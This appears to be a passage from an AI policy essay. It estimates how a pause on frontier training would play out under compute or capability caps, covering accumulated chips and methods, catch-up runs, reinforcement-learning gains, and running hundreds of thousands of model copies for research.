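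How sudden the change would be depends on what developers can train in the meantime. Under a cap on FLOP, they can use each new method immediately in runs of the old record size. The sixfold gain from new methods would then arrive gradually, and only the 4- to 10-fold increase in compute would come all at once. If the agreement instead forbids more capable models but allows small experiments, unused methods would accumulate along with the chips, and the whole 24- to 60-fold increase could arrive in one model.

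Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise the objection that a cap on loss would give developers a reason to keep looking for better pretraining methods that they weren't yet allowed to use fully. Those methods could then reach a rival outside the agreement through a spy or a leak. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They still support the cap, partly because the limits might last or end only gradually.

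Halting research would be much harder to enforce than capping large runs, because experiments can be small and researchers can develop ideas on paper to test when the pause ends. The last row of the table is therefore a lower limit that a real agreement probably wouldn't reach.

A catch-up run also couldn't speed up progress for long. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Anthropic's Mythos was such a run. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which could mean it was about five times as large. An unusually big increase in scale makes models more capable sooner, but the developer can't repeat it until it has many more chips.

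### Gaining capability without a record run

During a pause, developers could also use the growing stock of chips to get more out of existing models, for example by letting them reason longer before answering. o3 probably took at most 30% more training compute than GPT-4o, but its 0.74-unit lead is as large as the gain from about 80 times more compute. Most of that lead came from reinforcement learning, which taught the model to use long reasoning well. The benchmarks behind the 80-fold figure lean toward mathematics and reasoning, where such models do best. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lower estimate of about ten times.

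A cap on the size of new training runs would do little to stop models from improving, because a developer can add reinforcement learning to a model it has already pretrained. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training.

Extra chips alone would probably achieve less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the faster progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning as well as longer reasoning and more inference compute. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent gains don't depend on spending ever more on each task. Developers are therefore less likely to be able to keep up the pace of progress just by running old models on more chips.

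Developers could also run more copies. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, while generating text takes two. In the time a training run lasts, the same chips could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on, if they worked equally efficiently. Take a 100-day run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP, about what OpenAI's Abilene site could do:

- Training text: about 140 trillion tokens
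- Text the chips could generate in 100 days: about 420 trillion tokens, or 49 million a second
- At a fifth of the efficiency: about 10 million tokens a second
- Copies that each write 50 tokens a second: about 200,000

If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the developer could run about 900,000 copies after a one-year pause. The copies would be no more capable individually, but they could divide up large projects and check each other's work. They could also do AI research. If they raised the developer's research labor tenfold, a year's progress in methods would take three and a half months by Tadepalli's formula, even with no additional compute for experiments.
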